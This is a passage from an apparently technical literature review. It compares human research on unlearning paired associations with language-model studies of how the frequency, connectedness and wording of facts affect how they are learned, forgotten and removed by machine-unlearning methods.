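Martin's own experiment supported it. He reshuffled the pairs in a list, so that each stimulus got a response that had belonged to another, and compared this with pairing the old responses with new stimuli. Learning the reshuffled pairs was considerably harder than learning the pairs with new stimuli when the stimuli were meaningful, but not significantly harder when they were meaningless. When he later asked people to recall the six stimuli, they remembered about 5.9 of the meaningful ones and 3.5 of the meaningless ones. This fits the idea that people had attended only to parts of the meaningless stimuli, although meaningful items are easier to recall anyway.

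Dismukes (1973), in *Intralist Stimulus Similarity, Stimulus Meaningfulness, and Transfer of Training*, tested the question with the A-B, A-C design. Eighty students learned six pairs, each with a number as the response, until they had made three perfect runs through the list. Half the students had nouns as stimuli, such as MIRAGE and GRAVITY, and half had strings of three consonants, such as FGJ and KCP. The second list paired three of the old stimuli with new numbers and added three new stimuli with numbers of their own. Students who had nouns made significantly more errors on the old stimuli than on the new ones, but those who had consonant strings showed no significant difference.

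Knight's own experiment was larger, with 288 students, but it did not use the A-B, A-C design. All the items were three-letter syllables, with association values of either 0–20% or 93–100%. In one condition, the old stimulus became the response to a new one, so a student who had learned a response to ZIL would then learn to answer ZIL to a different syllable. Knight also varied how well the students learned the first list: until they got half the pairs right, until they got all of them right once, or for half as many trials again after that.

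The table gives the average number of errors that students made before their first perfect run through the second list. Knight's figures are for students who had studied the first list until they completed one perfect run.

| Experiment | Items | Errors when an old item got a new partner | Errors on entirely new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dismukes | Unrelated nouns | 7.65 | 4.25 |
| Dismukes | Nouns with similar meanings | 8.40 | 6.25 |
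| Dismukes | Consonant strings with no letters in common | 8.10 | 8.35 |
| Dismukes | Consonant strings made from the same three letters | 15.70 | 15.60 |
| Knight | Syllables with high association value | 42.42 | 27.00 |
| Knight | Syllables with low association value | 120.67 | 128.75 |

In both experiments, meaningful items were harder to learn with a new partner if they already had an old one, while an old partner made little difference for meaningless items. But neither experiment found that meaningful items were harder to re-pair than meaningless ones. Students in Knight's experiment made about a third as many errors when they re-paired meaningful syllables as when they re-paired meaningless ones. In Dismukes's experiment, unrelated nouns produced far fewer errors than dissimilar consonant strings when both were new (4.25 against 8.35), but only slightly fewer when both had an old partner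 (7.65 against 8.10). Overall, prior learning reduced the advantage of a meaningful stimulus, sometimes to nearly nothing.

Even the relative effect should be treated with caution. Dismukes's thesis reports the interaction between type of stimulus and prior pairing as significant at the 1% level, but the F statistic it gives for errors, 4.69, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03. Nouns and consonant strings also differ in much more than association value, since nouns are easier to pronounce and picture. In Knight's experiment, when the old response became the stimulus for a new response, interference from prior learning didn't differ reliably between meaningful and meaningless syllables. This condition is arguably closer to A-B, A-C than the one in the table, because people have to learn a new response to the old item.

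Earlier studies also disagreed. Dismukes counts three that found more negative transfer with more meaningful stimuli, one that found only slight evidence of it, and one that found none. Dismukes suggests that the type of response might explain the disagreement, because the clearer effects came from experiments that used numbers or nonsense syllables as responses, while the weaker effects came from those that used longer words.

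Another possible explanation, besides encoding variability, is that the learner can already tell an old consonant string apart from the others. That benefit could cancel out interference from the old partner, even if the old link interferes as much as it does for a noun. Nouns are already easy to tell apart, so they would gain less. If this explanation were right, old strings should have had the greatest advantage when all the strings used the same three letters, but in Dismukes's results they had none. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the old strings in the second list shared no letters with the new ones, which made the list less confusing than it might have been.

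How well people know the old pairing also seems to matter. In Knight's experiment, students who had learned only half of the first list made fewer errors when meaningful stimuli were reused as responses than they did with new pairs (29.50 against 42.40). Once students had learned the whole list, they did worse with the reused stimuli than with new pairs. An item's familiarity helps from early on, but the old link interferes only once it is fairly strong.

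All these experiments measured how quickly people learned the new partner. Dismukes and Knight did not test afterwards whether people still remembered the old one, so their results cannot show that old associations survive better when the stimuli are meaningful. Martin had people return to the original pairs, which they found easier when the stimuli were meaningless. He concluded that people had unlearned the old links of the meaningful stimuli but had only switched to a different way of seeing the meaningless ones. If so, the stimuli that were harder to re-pair also lost more of their old associations, the opposite of what we would expect if having many associations protected each one.

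### When the new answer is related to the old one

Most of the older experiments paired a stimulus with two unrelated responses. *Semantic relatedness retroactively boosts memory and promotes memory interdependence across episodes* (Antony, Romero and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments, with 1,000 people in total, that varied how closely the two responses were related. Participants first learned 45 pairs of unrelated words, such as "peace" and "razor". They then learned a second list, in which some of the first words were paired with a new word, such as "peace" with "shave". Other pairs had no counterpart in the second list and served as the comparison. Participants were tested either five minutes or two days later.

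Learning a closely related new answer generally helped people remember the old one. The researchers found interference from changed answers only when the new answers ranged from unrelated to closely related and the test came after five minutes. They scored relatedness by how similarly two words are used in large collections of text. On their fitted lines, recall of the old answer after five minutes was about 14 percentage points below the comparison pairs at a score of zero, and about 3 points above for the most closely related answers, with scores near 0.95. After two days, the figures were roughly 1 point below and 18 points above. The loss for unrelated answers had therefore nearly disappeared, which resembles the weaker form of spontaneous recovery, since the loss is measured against pairs that people were also forgetting.

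A companion study by the same group, *Semantic relatedness proactively benefits learning, memory, and interdependence across episodes*, tested memory for the second answer using nearly the same materials. People generally learned the second answer faster when it was closely related to the first. In the two-day experiment with the wider range of relatedness, people remembered the most related third of changed answers better than entirely new pairs, and the least related third worse. As relatedness increased, people did not become more likely to give the first answer by mistake, and in this experiment they became less likely to.

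The researchers think that learning "shave" reminds people of "razor", which gives them extra practice with the old answer and links the two answers in memory. Consistent with this, people tended to remember both answers or neither when the two were closely related. When Antony and colleagues had people only study the pairs, without testing themselves, the benefit for old answers was modest and this link did not appear.

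Replacing an answer with a related one can make the original easier to recall, which helps a learner who wants to remember both lists but is a problem for removal. Other kinds of similarity may have the opposite effect. Postman, Keppel and Stark (1965) found substantially more unlearning when both lists used the same kind of response than when, for example, the first list used adjectives and the second used letters. The words in Antony and colleagues' pairs were related in meaning, whereas two adjectives may have nothing in common except being adjectives. Paris and Lyon are both the same kind of thing and closely related, so it isn't obvious which result would apply to someone learning that Lyon was now the capital of France.

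These studies varied the relation between an old and a new answer, so they also don't test the effect of association value. The number of associations a word such as "peace" has doesn't affect how closely "razor" is related to "shave".

### Meanings that people already had

In nearly all of this work, the association that might be weakened is one the experimenter had taught shortly before. Dismukes's students learned a new number for GRAVITY in place of an old one. They didn't learn a new meaning for the word, and nobody tested whether what they already knew about gravity had weakened. The same is true of Knight's syllables and the word pairs in the two recent studies.

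Two findings come somewhat closer. The experiments with Catholic and Protestant names show that associations people learned outside the laboratory can make new ones harder to learn, but the researchers did not try to weaken the old ones. Kanungo, Lambert and Mauer proposed that heavily repeated words temporarily lose their meaning. That would be a loss of existing associations, but they did not compare words with many associations to words with few.

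None of these experiments shows that people find it harder to unlearn the prior meaning of an item with many associations than of one with few, so for people the idea is still a conjecture. A direct test would have people list their associations to words like "kitchen" and to items with only one or two associations, train them on replacements for some of those associations, and ask for the lists again some days later. It would also have to train both kinds of item equally well, because Knight's results suggest that how well people know an old association can matter as much as how meaningful the item is.

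## What "densely associated" means for a language model

Noble measured a word's associations by giving people a minute to write them down. Researchers have several ways to measure how heavily a language model represents a concept, and a typical experiment uses only one or two. These measures often give different results, so a finding about "popular" or "entangled" knowledge depends on which measure the researchers used.

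### Counting in the training text

The frequency of an entity, such as France, is the number of times it appears in the training text. Researchers usually count these appearances by searching for the name. But a search for "Buffalo" finds the American city, the football team and the animal. Searching for "Buffalo Bills" instead misses every passage that only calls them "the team". A common substitute is the number of views of the entity's Wikipedia page, which doesn't require access to the training text.

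Co-occurrence is the number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a fact. A high count means that both are mentioned often, but two frequently mentioned entities may rarely appear together. The measure is rough, because a report on a football match in Paris can add to the count for France and Paris without mentioning that Paris is the capital.

Frequency alone can be a poor predictor. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the real names in 100 documents with invented ones and measured how much less accurately a model then answered questions about them. If a model knows more about frequent names, it should lose more when they disappear. The correlation between average name frequency and the loss was −0.10, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.25 to 0.03. (Averaging over all the names in a document could hide an effect for individual facts.)

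### Links, confidence and shared structure

Connection is the number of other facts an entity takes part in. Researchers usually measure it by counting the entity's links in a knowledge graph, a network whose nodes are entities and whose links are the relations between them. Ma and colleagues treat connection as one aspect of how popular a piece of knowledge is, alongside frequency and co-occurrence.

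In *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, Shah, Hu and Le (2025) built graphs by linking characters and places that appear in the same chapter of the Harry Potter books, and people and topics mentioned together in Wikipedia's articles on US senators. The Harry Potter graph has 1,296 entities and 35,922 links, or about 55 links per entity. These links show co-occurrence, but not that the text states a fact about the two entities.

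Shah and colleagues then scored each prompt by adding up the entities in it, giving less weight to those further from the central entities in the graph. Before any unlearning, models answered high-scoring prompts correctly more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.51. But naming one more character in a question raises its score even if the question asks for the same fact, and the extra name may also give the model a clue.

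Confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer after a prompt containing the subject and relation. Measuring it requires no access to the training text, but the result depends on the wording of the prompt. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) trained a Llama 2 model on 862 facts about invented people, using one sentence per fact. The model assigned the answer an average probability of 0.95 in the training sentence and 0.47 in a paraphrase.

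Entanglement is how much two bodies of knowledge share structure inside the model. Wybitul and colleagues found that unlearning does less collateral damage when two domains are less entangled. To measure entanglement, they ran passages from both domains through the model, averaged each passage's final-layer hidden states into one vector, and scaled all the vectors to the same length. Each domain then forms a cloud of points, and the more the clouds overlap, the more entangled the domains are. This measure describes a pair of domains, such as biology and everything else, so it doesn't directly give a score for a single fact.

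*A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* (2026) scores individual items using their circuits (the parts of the network that the model relies on for each item). However, it uses an unlearning loss to decide which circuits are typical of easy and hard items, so the score can be used to predict difficulty but isn't independent evidence that dense association causes it.

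The word "entanglement" has other meanings in this literature. Shah and colleagues use it for their graph scores, and Wu and colleagues use it for facts that are interwoven in the same passage of training text. Either kind of entanglement could lead to shared structure inside a model, but neither is a measure of that structure.

### The closest equivalent of Noble's count

Connection is closest to Noble's $m$, because it counts different associates and ignores how often each one is repeated. But Noble counted people's own responses, while a graph describes a database or a collection of text, and the model may have learned only some of the graph's links. Confidence is measured from the model itself, but only for one answer at a time, which is like asking people only how readily "kitchen" brings "stove" to mind.

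A researcher could instead copy Noble's procedure and ask the model. In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked 20 models for everything they knew about an entity, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. No model covered more than 35% of the facts in these reference texts. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, covered 26.4%, and the texts supported 67.1% of its statements. The much smaller GPT-5 Nano was more accurate, at 82.7%, but covered only 8.9% of the facts.

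A short list may mean that the model has few associations, or only that it stopped early. The format also matters, since asking for statements in a standard form made them more accurate but reduced their coverage. It's unclear how to count false statements, too. Noble didn't need to check whether an association was true, but a model's false statement may be either a stable association or something it made up on the spot. Giordano and Razniewski were comparing models, so they didn't test whether models learn new facts more easily about entities with longer lists.

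Having more associations may not make each one easier to retrieve. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) gives each token a diversity index, based on how many different answers it is related to. Models tended to attend more to tokens with a low index, presumably because a token with few related answers is a better clue to the right one.

### Cases where the measures disagree

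The table gives the values one would expect for four facts. They are estimates from the definitions, not measurements.

| Fact | Frequency of the entity | Co-occurrence | Connection | Confidence | Entanglement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France | High | High | High | High | Probably high |
| A famous singer's first piano teacher | High | Low | High | Low | Hard to predict |
| An advertising slogan, always in the same words | High | High | Low | High in those words | Probably low |
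| The telephone code of the country where Mozart was born | High | Low | High | Depends on whether the model combines facts | Probably high |

Capital cities are popular examples, but they can't show which measure matters, because they score high on all of them.

The piano teacher example shows that an entity's frequency can be a misleading measure of how often a fact about it appears. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training text of small models and found that each doubling of the number of exposures raised accuracy by about the same amount. Studies of natural text have found much slower learning, possibly because they counted every mention of the entity, including those that didn't state the fact.

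A model's high confidence in the slogan may reflect only recitation. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) gave models the beginnings of memorized passages, with and without other text before them. The longer the beginning, the less the other text affected the probability the model assigned to the rest of the passage. A model could therefore complete a slogan very reliably while associating almost nothing else with the brand.

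Very few texts probably mention Mozart along with 43, the telephone code of the country where he was born, so the connection between them would rank among the rarest facts if measured by co-occurrence. But it is well documented that Mozart was born in Salzburg, that Salzburg is in Austria, and that Austria's telephone code is 43, and a model that knows these facts might work out the connection.

### What the LMEnt models learned and forgot

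In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models on English Wikipedia (3.6 billion tokens in 10.5 million passages). The models have 170 million, 600 million or 1 billion weights, and the four models of each size were trained on one, two, four or six passes through the text. To trace where each entity appears, the researchers marked about 400 million mentions using Wikipedia's own links, a program that matches names to entities, and another that works out what phrases such as "the team" refer to. The models never saw these marks. When the researchers used the marks to retrieve passages about an entity, at least 97% of the results were about the right one, even in long lists. Precision fell to 84% when they searched by exact name and to 27% when they included aliases and ignored capital letters.

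LMEnt measured recall with PopQA, a set of questions about entities that range from famous to obscure. It compared the 1-billion-weight model's accuracy with page views and with the number of passages that mentioned the subject, the answer or both. Accuracy most closely tracked the number of passages that mentioned both, and the same pattern appeared in three other open models trained on a wider range of text. The paper shows this in graphs without correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how large the advantage over page views is. The LMEnt models answered up to 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. Larger models did better on pairs that shared at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer pairs.

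They also tested the 1-billion-weight model every 20,000 training steps. A fact counted as learned if the model had failed on it at one checkpoint and answered at least one question about it correctly at the next, and as forgotten if the reverse happened. Both learning and forgetting increased with how often the subject and answer had appeared together between the two checkpoints. The model forgot 5.2% of the facts with more than 1,000 co-occurrences and learned 8% of those with one to ten. Frequency therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will keep a fact. It may still make facts resistant in other ways, since in-context edits to these models succeeded less often when the subject and original answer co-occurred often.

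A model can forget a larger number of frequent facts than rare ones because it has learned far more of them, so the larger number doesn't show that frequent facts are less stable. Suppose a model knows 60 of 100 frequent facts and forgets five, and knows four of 100 rare facts and forgets two. It has forgotten about 8% of the frequent facts it knew and half of the rare ones. Some of the apparent forgetting may come from answers that were barely right at one checkpoint and barely wrong at the next.

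The counts may also be misleading, because "Donald Trump", "the 47th president" and "he" all count equally as mentions. For facts with one to ten co-occurrences, the text always named both entities explicitly, whether or not the model later answered correctly. Among more frequent facts, those the model got right had a slightly higher share of explicit mentions, and the gap was larger above 1,000 co-occurrences. A fact with 1,000 co-occurrences may therefore have given the model far fewer than 1,000 clear chances to learn it, which could help explain why the model forgets some frequent facts. Nobody has tested this by replacing the pronouns with names and retraining the model. The model also learned facts about countries and facts about religion fastest at different stages of training.

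### Repetition and variety

A fact that appears often usually also appears in many different contexts, so it is hard to tell from natural text whether frequency or variety helps a model learn it. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, separated the two by continuing the training of existing models on 36 new documents about computer science, law and medicine. Some models were trained on repeated copies of the original document, some on paraphrases of it, and some on "auxiliary views", which presented the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. Every version had the same total number of tokens. The table gives multiple-choice accuracy for a model with 7 billion weights, trained under conditions close to its original pretraining.

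| Added training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions from those facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original document only | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The auxiliary views contained the tested phrases less often than the original or the paraphrases did, so a prediction based on phrase counts would have been the opposite of the actual result. Confidence and accuracy also ranked the models differently. Models trained only on auxiliary views gave the document's exact phrases a lower probability than models trained repeatedly on the original, but answered more of the multiple-choice questions correctly.

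This is good evidence that variety helps learning independently of repetition, at least in larger models. The benefit was slight at 1 billion weights, noticeable at 7 billion, and grew with size. The largest LMEnt models have 1 billion weights, so results from them may understate how much variety matters in the models people use now. The main experiments also relied on auxiliary views written by another language model. Views written by people gave similar results, but the researchers tried this with only two documents.

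In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a model 20 invented facts one after another, using either the same statement repeatedly or 24 varied examples for each fact. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about earlier facts when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that variety makes a fact last longer.

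They then tested whether the variety had protected the earlier facts. They taught a model one fact and then ten more, using either repetition or varied examples for the first fact and, independently, for the later ones. When the model learned the later facts from varied examples, its accuracy on the first fact was 47.8% if it had learned that fact by repetition and 44.2% if it had learned it from varied examples. When it learned the later facts by repetition, the figures were 9.0% and 7.8%. How well the model kept the first fact therefore depended mainly on how it learned the later ones.

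Wu and colleagues also tested whether learning a fact from several paraphrases makes it harder to unlearn. They fine-tuned models on either one description of each fact or several paraphrases, then applied two unlearning methods and measured how well the models lost the targeted facts while keeping the rest. Unlearning worked as well or better on the paraphrased facts in 44 of 48 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. Because the fine-tuning was short, the result may not apply to facts that appear throughout pretraining.

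## Whether frequent facts are harder to unlearn

Gottesman and colleagues observed their models gaining and losing facts during ordinary training. Krishnan and colleagues instead removed facts deliberately and compared the results for more and less frequent ones. They started with small models they had trained on facts about invented people, then used a larger model that had learned real facts from ordinary text.

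### The experiment with invented people

The researchers generated biographies of 10,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's birthday, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and employer's city. The researchers also generated six questions with answers for each person. Half of the people formed a retain group, and the researchers divided the rest about equally into a high-count group, a low-count group and a utility group. They used the utility group to check whether unlearning damaged the model's knowledge of people it was not meant to forget. Each person in the high-count group had ten times as many biographies as anyone else, all stating the same facts in different words.

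They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 million to 210 million weights, on all the biographies but only on the retain group's questions. To answer a question about anyone else, a model had to restate a fact it had learned from a biography. By the end of training, the models scored close to 99% on completing biographies and about 80% on unseen questions. The score measures how much of the correct wording appears in the output. The models learned to answer questions about high-count people sooner, but scores for the groups were nearly equal by the end.

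The researchers then ran 20 epochs (passes) of unlearning on the questions about one attribute, such as the employer, for either the high-count or the low-count people, without using the biographies. In the 20-million-weight model, the score on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups, along similar curves. But when the researchers gave the model the beginning of a biography and let it continue, it scored about 20 points higher for high-count people than for low-count people, so testing only the questions would have hidden the effect of frequency. Results were similar for other attributes and model sizes, and with both gradient ascent and SimNPO.

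The model still lost the answer in the form that the unlearning targeted, even when it had seen the fact ten times as often. But the extra exposure made the fact more likely to survive in another form, which means it was suppressed rather than removed. Some of the drop in question scores came from general damage to question answering, since the model's question score for people in the utility group fell by 25%, while its biography score for them fell by only 10%.

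With refusal training, by contrast, frequency made no visible difference. Biography completion stayed at 98% or above for both groups. The phrase "I don't know" had never appeared in the models' earlier training, and Krishnan and colleagues think the models memorized it as a response to these questions. If so, the result isn't evidence against an effect of frequency, because refusal training hardly removed anything from either group.

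Gradient ascent still reduced the question scores of larger models, but these models retained more of the biographies. Size may not be the only reason, because the researchers used gentler settings for the two larger models. They lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, from 0.0002 to 0.00008 and gave the retain loss somewhat more weight.

### Real facts in OLMo

For real facts, the researchers used OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights whose training text is public. They tested capitals, book authors and facts from zsRE, a question set covering many kinds of Wikipedia facts. They counted how often each subject appeared within 200 tokens of its answer in that text, and sorted the facts into low-, medium- and high-count groups. They made the model unlearn up to 100 facts from either the low- or the high-count group, using the medium-count facts as the retain set. The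 table gives the median co-occurrence count in each group.

| Facts | Low count | Medium count | High count | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 4,897 | 202,202 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| zsRE | 226 | 1,940 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Book authors | 124 | 7,436 | 21,362 | 172 |

Even a typical low-count capital appears near its country's name almost 5,000 times, more than twice as often as a typical medium-count zsRE fact appears with its answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about facts that appear only once or twice in a model's training data. The experiment with invented people has the same limitation, because the small models were trained on the same text 100 times.

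When unlearning did similar damage to the model's general usefulness, high-count facts usually kept more of their original score on reworded questions than low-count facts did. Where the high-count facts' score fell as far, the model still scored at least 99% on a true-or-false test of them. This held for capitals and zsRE facts under gradient ascent, SimNPO and refusal training.

The results for books were weaker. Krishnan and colleagues note an advantage for high-count books only on generated answers with gradient ascent, only on the true-or-false test with refusal training, and on neither with SimNPO. Books had the smallest ratio between the high-count and low-count groups, and the counts can be misleading. *The Tragedy of Othello, The Moor of Venice* is in the low-count group because it appears near Shakespeare's name only 128 times, presumably because few people write out the full title.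 OLMo's training data must have included the fact that Shakespeare wrote *Othello* far more often.

### Producing an answer and recognizing it

The true-or-false test gives the model ten labelled examples, then a question with its correct answer, and compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word. Unlearning does not train the model on that choice, so a model can fail to produce "Beijing" and still recognize it as the capital of China. McGovern's matching test also separated producing an answer from recognizing it, but in people.

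The true-or-false test seems to have used only correct pairs from the forget set, so a model that had started answering "True" to everything would also pass. One of the ten examples is also mislabelled, marking as false the answer that sharks are not mammals. A general bias towards "True" wouldn't explain why scores fell further for low-count facts. But China and Beijing appear together so often that the model might accept the pair because it is familiar, without retaining how the two are related.

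The two kinds of test also gave different results for damage to the rest of the model. OLMo got worse at answering unrelated questions in its own words, but its scores on tests that only compare the probabilities of given answers hardly changed. A drop in scores on generated answers therefore reflects both the loss of the targeted facts and a weaker ability to answer questions, so it probably overstates how much of the targeted knowledge is gone.

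### Whether frequency explains the difference

The groups of invented people started with nearly equal scores, so the high-count facts didn't survive merely because the model knew more of them. The model may still have been more confident in those facts, since a score near 99% doesn't show whether it gave its answers a probability of 0.95 or 0.9999. If frequency makes facts harder to unlearn by raising the model's confidence, the finding would still hold, and developers could predict resistance from that confidence without access to the training text. For OLMo, Krishnan and colleagues sorted facts by count alone and plotted most scores relative to their starting values, so the groups could have differed in both accuracy and confidence from the start.

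Some of the real answers were also easier to guess. The high-count zsRE questions ask what brewing produces and which continent Mozambique is in. A model that had lost these facts could still guess beer and Africa. It would be less likely to guess which channel showed *Football This Week*, one of the low-count questions. Guessing could therefore explain part of why frequent zsRE facts seemed harder to unlearn. It can't explain the whole effect, because capitals are much harder to guess and showed the same pattern, and the researchers drew the invented people's details at random from the same lists for every group.

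The effect of the learning rate is harder to rule out. For each set of real facts and each method, Krishnan and colleagues used the same settings for both groups, chosen after a search in which OLMo collapsed more often than it forgot effectively. Unlearning can change abruptly with these settings. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried refusal training at four learning rates on a model that takes images and text. After eight epochs, accuracy on the fruits it was supposed to forget had hardly changed at the three lower rates, while the highest rate worked. If frequent facts need only a slightly higher rate, a comparison at one setting could exaggerate the difference. Krishnan and colleagues partly deal with this by comparing the groups when the models had lost similar amounts of usefulness. It would be better to run each group at many settings and plot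 forgetting against damage, as Wu and colleagues did in their paraphrase experiments.

Varied wording is another possible explanation. The high-count people had more biographies and more wordings, and the test used newly worded biographies, where varied training should help most. Wu and colleagues' result on paraphrased facts points towards repetition instead, but they taught only three paraphrases per fact.

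They also found that the text surrounding a fact affects how selectively a model unlearns it. They scored unlearning on a scale where 0.5 means that the model loses targeted facts and facts it should keep at the same rate, and higher scores are better. When models had learned each fact about the invented people from its own paraphrased sentences, the scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.72. When the facts came mixed together in a summary of the person's life, the scores ranged from 0.45 to 0.61, so unlearning was barely selective. Rewriting the summaries as lists of separate statements raised the scores by 0.09 to 0.14. Famous people's details often appear in summaries of this kind, so some of the apparent effect of frequency in natural text may come from the surrounding text.

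Researchers can separate fame from frequency by controlling the training text. *Hubble* (2025) inserted passages, biographies and test questions, each up to 256 times, into the pretraining text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. The passages included extracts from popular and unpopular books, inserted equally often. The smaller model memorized both about equally well, and the larger one memorized the popular books only slightly better. At least for reciting passages, how often the passage is repeated seems to matter much more than the book's fame.

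Memorization also depends on when the material appears in training. When the Hubble researchers inserted material only during the first quarter of training, the finished model hadn't memorized it. When they inserted it only during the last quarter, the model memorized more than when they spread it across all of training. A model can therefore memorize one fact much better than another that appears equally often in its training data.

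The Hubble researchers also tested unlearning, but only on material inserted 256 times. They held the count fixed because Krishnan and colleagues had shown that it affects results. Their models would suit the missing experiment well. It would unlearn material inserted 16, 64 and 256 times and compare each result with a model trained without any of it. The invented biographies are good evidence that repeated exposure, in varied wording, helps a fact survive in forms that unlearning doesn't target. The OLMo results make it likely that something similar holds for real facts, but they can't show how much of the difference is due to frequency itself.

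### Facts from pretraining and facts from fine-tuning

Many unlearning benchmarks, like TOFU, use invented facts that the model learns by fine-tuning. *PULSE* (2025), a benchmark for models that take images as input, warned that facts from pretraining may be harder or easier to remove than fine-tuned ones, and tested the two kinds separately.

Chew and colleagues made a closer comparison in October 2026, using LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They paired real people and landmarks with invented ones, fine-tuned the models on the invented ones, and then applied NPO with the same settings to both members of each pair. Accuracy on the invented material collapsed within the first epoch, while accuracy on the real material fell much more slowly. The average over eight methods showed the same pattern, but with a smaller gap, because some methods barely worked and others ruined the model.

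They also tested nine unlearning methods on real people, landmarks, car brands and fruits. The table shows Qwen3-VL's accuracy on multiple-choice questions with images and wordings that were not used during unlearning.

| Method | To forget, with image | To forget, text only | To keep, with image | To keep, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.8% | 86.3% | 86.7% | 85.3% |
| NPO | 68.6% | 66.2% | 65.4% | 68.4% |
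| GradDiff | 13.9% | 31.1% | 56.7% | 68.1% |
| RMU | 2.5% | 83.9% | 84.3% | 85.3% |
| SCRUB | 3.1% | 41.2% | 84.1% | 87.0% |

NPO damaged the knowledge the model should keep about as much as the knowledge it should forget. RMU stopped the model from answering questions about a picture, but when a text question named the same thing, the model answered almost as well as before. SCRUB, which trains the model to differ from a frozen copy of itself on the forget set and to match it elsewhere, did best on this model. On LLaVA, though, SCRUB lowered text-only accuracy only from 79.9% to 75.2%. The questions offer four options, so a model that didn't know the answer would get about 25% by guessing, and scores far below that aren't a sign of clean removal either.

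Chew and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for why pretrained knowledge should cost more to remove. Let $\gamma$ be how far the score on the target knowledge has to fall, and suppose that this score changes by at most $K$ for each unit of distance that the weights move. The weights must then move at least $\gamma/K$. Suppose also that moving a distance $d$ can improve the model's other knowledge by at most $\varepsilon_0 d$, and that it carries a penalty of at least $\mu d^2/2$. The cost to other knowledge is then at least

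$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

which is positive whenever $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/2K$. For fine-tuned knowledge, by contrast, one can go back to the weights from before fine-tuning at no cost.

The argument depends heavily on the penalty, which Chew and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Assuming that moving the weights far enough in any direction harms other knowledge comes close to assuming the conclusion. Returning to the weights from before fine-tuning avoids the penalty, but it is of limited use because it discards everything the model learned in fine-tuning. On TOFU, that would include facts about the invented authors whom the model is supposed to remember.

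The comparison doesn't isolate frequency, because real and invented landmarks also differ in their connections to other facts and in when the model learned them. Chew and colleagues also fine-tuned and unlearned with small add-on matrices, leaving the original weights fixed, and facts added this way might be unusually easy to remove the same way. Even so, the result is a good reason to treat success on invented, fine-tuned facts as an optimistic estimate of success on real ones. Inserting invented facts during pretraining, as Krishnan and colleagues and the Hubble researchers did, avoids much of this problem, and researchers still know exactly how often each fact appeared.

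### Predicting which facts resist

Some facts resist unlearning more than others even when their frequency is about the same. TOFU has 20 questions for each of its authors, and the model learns them all in the same round of fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning* nevertheless reports large differences among them. Its difficulty score depends on how similar a question's circuit is to a typical easy one ($s_E$) and to a typical hard one ($s_H$):

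$$\text{difficulty}=\frac{1-s_E}{(1-s_E)+(1-s_H)}$$

A score near 0 predicts that the question will be easy to unlearn, and a score near 1 that it will be hard. The researchers used the scores to choose easy and hard forget sets for a Llama model with 1 billion weights. Averaged over four methods, unlearning effectiveness was 57.8 out of 100 on TOFU's standard forget set, 61.1 on the easy set and 43.7 on the hard set. Unlearning the hard set also damaged retained facts slightly more.

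The hard questions relied more on connections in later layers, including direct links to the output, and used more of these connections. The easy ones relied more on a small set of connections in early and middle layers. These differences are a matter of degree, since the link from the input to the first MLP, for example, appeared in 72% of easy circuits and 53% of hard ones. The researchers found no relation between difficulty and the length of the text. The facts were invented and learned in fine-tuning, so these results don't show that frequent facts from pretraining have "hard" circuits.

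A different measure does link difficulty to frequency. Feng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models*, add small random changes $\delta$ to the weights $\theta$ and measure how much the model's predictions for a text move:

$$\text{MRD}(x;\theta)=\left|\;\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\sum_t\frac{P_t(\theta)-P_t(\theta+\delta)}{P_t(\theta)}\right|$$

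Here $P_t$ is the log-probability of the text's token at position $t$. If the predictions hardly change, the text should be hard to unlearn. The idea comes from human memory, where long-established memories tend to survive minor brain injuries. Feng and colleagues report that frequent texts, and texts with strong associations to other texts, are harder to unlearn by this measure. They also found that NPO usually preserved the model better than GradDiff, but GradDiff did better for some texts, so a comparison of methods can depend on which facts the researchers choose.

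Because this measure divides by the log-probability, it can make a very confident answer look fragile, and so easy to unlearn. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.98, its log-probability doubles in size, a relative change of about 100%, while a fall from 0.10 to 0.09 is a relative change of about 5%. When the circuit researchers scored all the TOFU questions with both measures, the scores had a correlation of −0.27. Questions that scored as harder on one measure were, if anything, slightly easier on the other, so at most one of them can be a good general measure of difficulty.

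*Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) seems to take the opposite view, that unusual examples are hard to unlearn. It scores how strongly a model has memorized an example by how much less often the model would get it right if trained on all the data except that example. High-scoring examples tend to be atypical ones that the model learns late.

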